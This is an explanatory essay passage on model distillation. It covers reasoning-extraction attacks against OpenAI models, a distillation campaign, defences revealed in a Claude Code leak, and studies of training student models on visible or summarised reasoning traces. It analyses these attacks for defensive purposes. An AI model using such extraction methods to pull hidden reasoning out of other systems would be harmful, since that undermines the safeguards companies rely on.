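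OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes combining model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in the company's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began by early July 2026 and sought the models' hidden reasoning. The company says the operators never broke its encryption or reached stored conversations.

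None of these measures tilts output probabilities. The closest recorded examples are two defences revealed by a leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Libon and colleagues report that one silently adds false tool definitions to some sessions and the other summarises the model's reasoning between tool calls. Both change what a copier collects, but neither reweights the model's distribution over replies. The test results give companies little reason to start tilting, since it makes every user's output slightly worse, while detection and blocking mainly affect suspected copiers.

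Hiding the reasoning also has limits. Allouah and colleagues trained Llama on the traces that three commercial models show users, and it reached 52% to 55% on GSM8K, almost as high as when it was trained on traces from their undefended open teacher. Javaheri and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning, a student trained on summaries and answers did about as well on hard mathematics as one trained on full traces. A small gap appeared after a second round of training.

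OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion for coding and defensive security. O'Shei reports that, after fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning, students trained on exact traces beat students trained on summaries. The two findings can both be true, because a short summary may contain most of what a small model needs to solve a school mathematics problem but leave out much of the detail in a long programming task. If so, hiding the reasoning protects most on the longest tasks, which are also where companies worry most about misuse.

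It is also where users most need to see the reasoning. O'Shei objects that customers pay for these tokens and rely on them to notice when an autonomous agent is going wrong, often before it does any damage. None of the company figures measures this loss to users.

The company figures are also hard to compare with the academic ones because they don't measure how good the resulting student is. OpenAI measures how often an attack obtains hidden reasoning, and Anthropic measures how much data copiers collect. Cutting the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 by 90% to 99% would still leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million, while the students in the GSM8K experiments learned from about 5,000 traces. Copying a frontier model surely takes far more than 5,000, but nobody outside the companies can say whether a hundredfold reduction is enough to prevent it.

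Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that both companies have pressed the US government to act against copying by Chinese firms, but that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks technology can address it. Outsiders could test that view by training student models on whatever the defended services still release, letting the copier choose, edit and reweight the data.
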